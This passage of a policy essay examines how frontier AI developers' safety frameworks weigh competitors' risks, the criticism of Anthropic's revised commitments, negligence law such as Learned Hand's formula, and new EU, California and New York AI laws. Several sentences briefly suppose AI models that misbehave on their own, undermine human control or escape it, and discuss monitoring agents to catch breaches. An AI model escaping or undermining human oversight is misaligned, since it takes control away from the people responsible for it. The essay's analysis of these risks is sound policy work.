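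Anthropic defines the argument as one that takes into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" matters because if each of the five developers treats the other four as beyond its influence, each can say that its own care would lower the risk by only about six points, even though together they could lower it by 36.

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in its policy that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause, including from Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats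 to humanity's survival.

The condition about overall risk is the strictest part of the clause, but it gets weaker as more companies relax. The table of breaches, read from the bottom up, shows that the first of five careful developers to relax adds 8.6 points to the risk. The last adds only 5.9 points, to a total that is already 35%. Each company can therefore point to a smaller increase than the one before, even though together they raise the risk from 5% to 41%.

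Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also takes competitors into account. When a model could help people do serious harm, the company's decision whether to release it depends partly on what other public models can do and how well their developers have protected them. The company reasons that if similar models have few protections, releasing another probably adds little risk. The framework does not list this factor for releasing models that might automate AI research or undermine human control. This distinction is sensible because a criminal can switch to another company's model, whereas a model that misbehaves by itself adds harm even if similar models are already available.

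Google DeepMind allows itself to protect model weights less strictly than it recommends if it judges its security adequate, for example because it matches or exceeds the security of similar models. If every developer used this test, they could all stay at whatever level they started from. The company writes that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* objects that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

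### The critics, and the race to the top

The sharpest criticism of Anthropic's change concerns trust. In the forum debate on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant argued that Anthropic could have made its original pledge conditional on others doing the same but had clearly presented it as unconditional, a difference the participant called "massive". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't keep one.

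This criticism matters even to someone who accepts Anthropic's reasoning about competitors. On Hirshleifer's island, owners build higher dikes because they believe the others will. A company that withdraws a promise when keeping it becomes expensive makes everyone's future promises, including its own, less believable.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that good conduct by one company can spread, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When new employees join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, the table underestimates what one careful developer achieves. If a single competitor followed its example, the reduction in risk would more than double, from 5.9 points to 12.4.

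His evidence is mostly his own experience of recruiting. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is leading others into two races, one towards safer practice and one towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's best practice woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think the first race justifies the second.

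### Whether strictness is unfair

Caution can set back the company that chooses it. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic held its Mythos model back for four months for safety reasons. He has said this probably lost the company much of a lead of several months. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen its security and alignment.

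Outsiders can't easily check how much a company gives up through these delays. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run, and that the company alone decides when its precautions are good enough. Anthropic kept releasing products, and its shares rose about 7% on the day the delay made headlines, though the author can't say how much of that rise the delay caused. But in documents for investors before its stock market listing, Anthropic had warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, and false statements in such documents carry legal risk.

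Even if safety costs some companies more than others, a company's complaint is against its careless competitors and the governments that allow their carelessness. It doesn't entitle the company to put the people its product might hurt at greater risk. A haulage firm that pays for good brakes may lose contracts to one that doesn't. It can fairly ask the police to inspect the other firm's lorries, but letting its own brakes wear out would be unfair to pedestrians, who never agreed to make up for its lost business.

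Unfairness is therefore a good reason to support laws that bind everyone, as Amodei does. UA.News quotes him as saying that law is "the only way to ensure widespread compliance". He proposes that American law require risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators inside companies, and limit how fast AI may improve. Tech Trenches sees a commercial motive in his proposal. He could be right about the need for law and also have that motive, since a careful company benefits from rules that make its competitors bear the same costs.

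### When a whole industry is careless

American courts have considered whether following common practice is careful enough. In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a storm sank two of the barges. Other tugs had received radio forecasts of the storm and taken shelter, but the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had no working radio receivers.

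The owner could argue that few companies supplied their tugs with radios. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand accepted that this was not the general custom, but still held the tugs unseaworthy and their owner liable. A good receiver was cheap and would have saved the barges. Hand wrote that reasonable care is usually common care, but that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires.

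Fifteen years later, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, Hand suggested how to decide. A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while the man responsible for it was ashore. Hand compared the burden of the precaution, *B*, with the probability of an accident, *P*, and the loss it would cause, *L*. Leaving out the precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*

When the precaution only reduces the probability of an accident, *P* is the reduction. Suppose monitoring its agents costs a developer $20 million a year and cuts its chance of a serious breach from 10% to 1%, and a breach would cost its victims $500 million. Monitoring prevents $45 million in expected losses, so the developer should pay for it even if no competitor does. The formula includes the victims' losses, whereas a company choosing the most profitable level of security considers mainly its own.

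Competitors' carelessness can affect this calculation only by changing how much harm the precaution prevents. If any of the four other developers could cause the same loss, there is a 34% chance that it would happen anyway. Monitoring then prevents about $30 million in expected losses, which is still more than it costs. If the victims are the developer's own customers and no other developer's breach would expose them, monitoring still prevents the full $45 million in expected losses.

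Common practice is still useful evidence. If most developers monitor their agents during tests, monitoring is evidently practical, and a developer that doesn't do it will have trouble explaining why. There may be a good reason if hardly anyone does it. OpenAI already had suitable software before the Hugging Face breach but was not running it on the relevant tests. Someone applying Hand's formula would consider what other companies did in such tests, what running the software would have cost, and how much harm it would probably have prevented.

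Medicine has traditionally been an exception. Courts have usually accepted that a doctor who follows the profession's custom is not negligent, partly because judges and jurors don't know enough to second-guess it. AI developers could ask for similar treatment, since their work is at least as hard for outsiders to judge. But medical customs rest on long training, licensing and experience of what happens to patients, and AI developers have nothing comparable for agents that are a few months old. Even in medicine the exception has limits. In 1974 Washington's supreme court held two eye doctors liable for not testing a woman under 40 who lost much of her sight to glaucoma. The profession did not routinely test people that young, but the test was cheap and harmless.

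Hand's formula is much harder to use for AI catastrophes than for tugs. Hand later acknowledged that courts can seldom put numbers on the probability and the loss. Estimates of the chance that an AI will escape human control differ by factors of ten or more, so the formula can require almost any precaution or none, depending on whose estimate the court believes. The formula works best for familiar harms, such as stolen records and deleted databases, for which the human-level standard is also most plausible.

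### What the new laws require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Those who follow the code commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework. METR (2025) interprets this as requiring developers to meet and exceed best practices. On that reading, matching competitors is not enough, and the standard rises as research improves.

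The code lets developers define the levels of risk they will accept. It also makes a marginal risk argument, exempting a model from its security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one. This is one of the better uses of such an argument, since a thief has little reason to steal a model worse than one available for free. But the argument doesn't justify relaxing other precautions, because the weaker model might still delete a customer's files.

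California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must describe how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", but the law doesn't make common practice the test for compliance. It also sets no minimum level of safety, so a developer whose framework promises little has few obligations beyond those such as reporting serious incidents.

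SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that a model provides if much the same information is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can claim this exclusion by citing a textbook that already contains the dangerous information, but not by citing a competitor's chatbot.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of what their competitors did. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, drops that ban and largely follows California's approach of making developers publish their frameworks and keep to them.

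Some companies keep their own rules separate from the legal requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal obligations, including those under the EU's AI Act, while its Preparedness Framework describes the company's own approach, which may go further. In the United States, a developer that complies with these transparency laws can still face an ordinary negligence claim when its system hurts someone. A published framework would then be evidence of what the developer knew about the danger and which precautions it considered practical.
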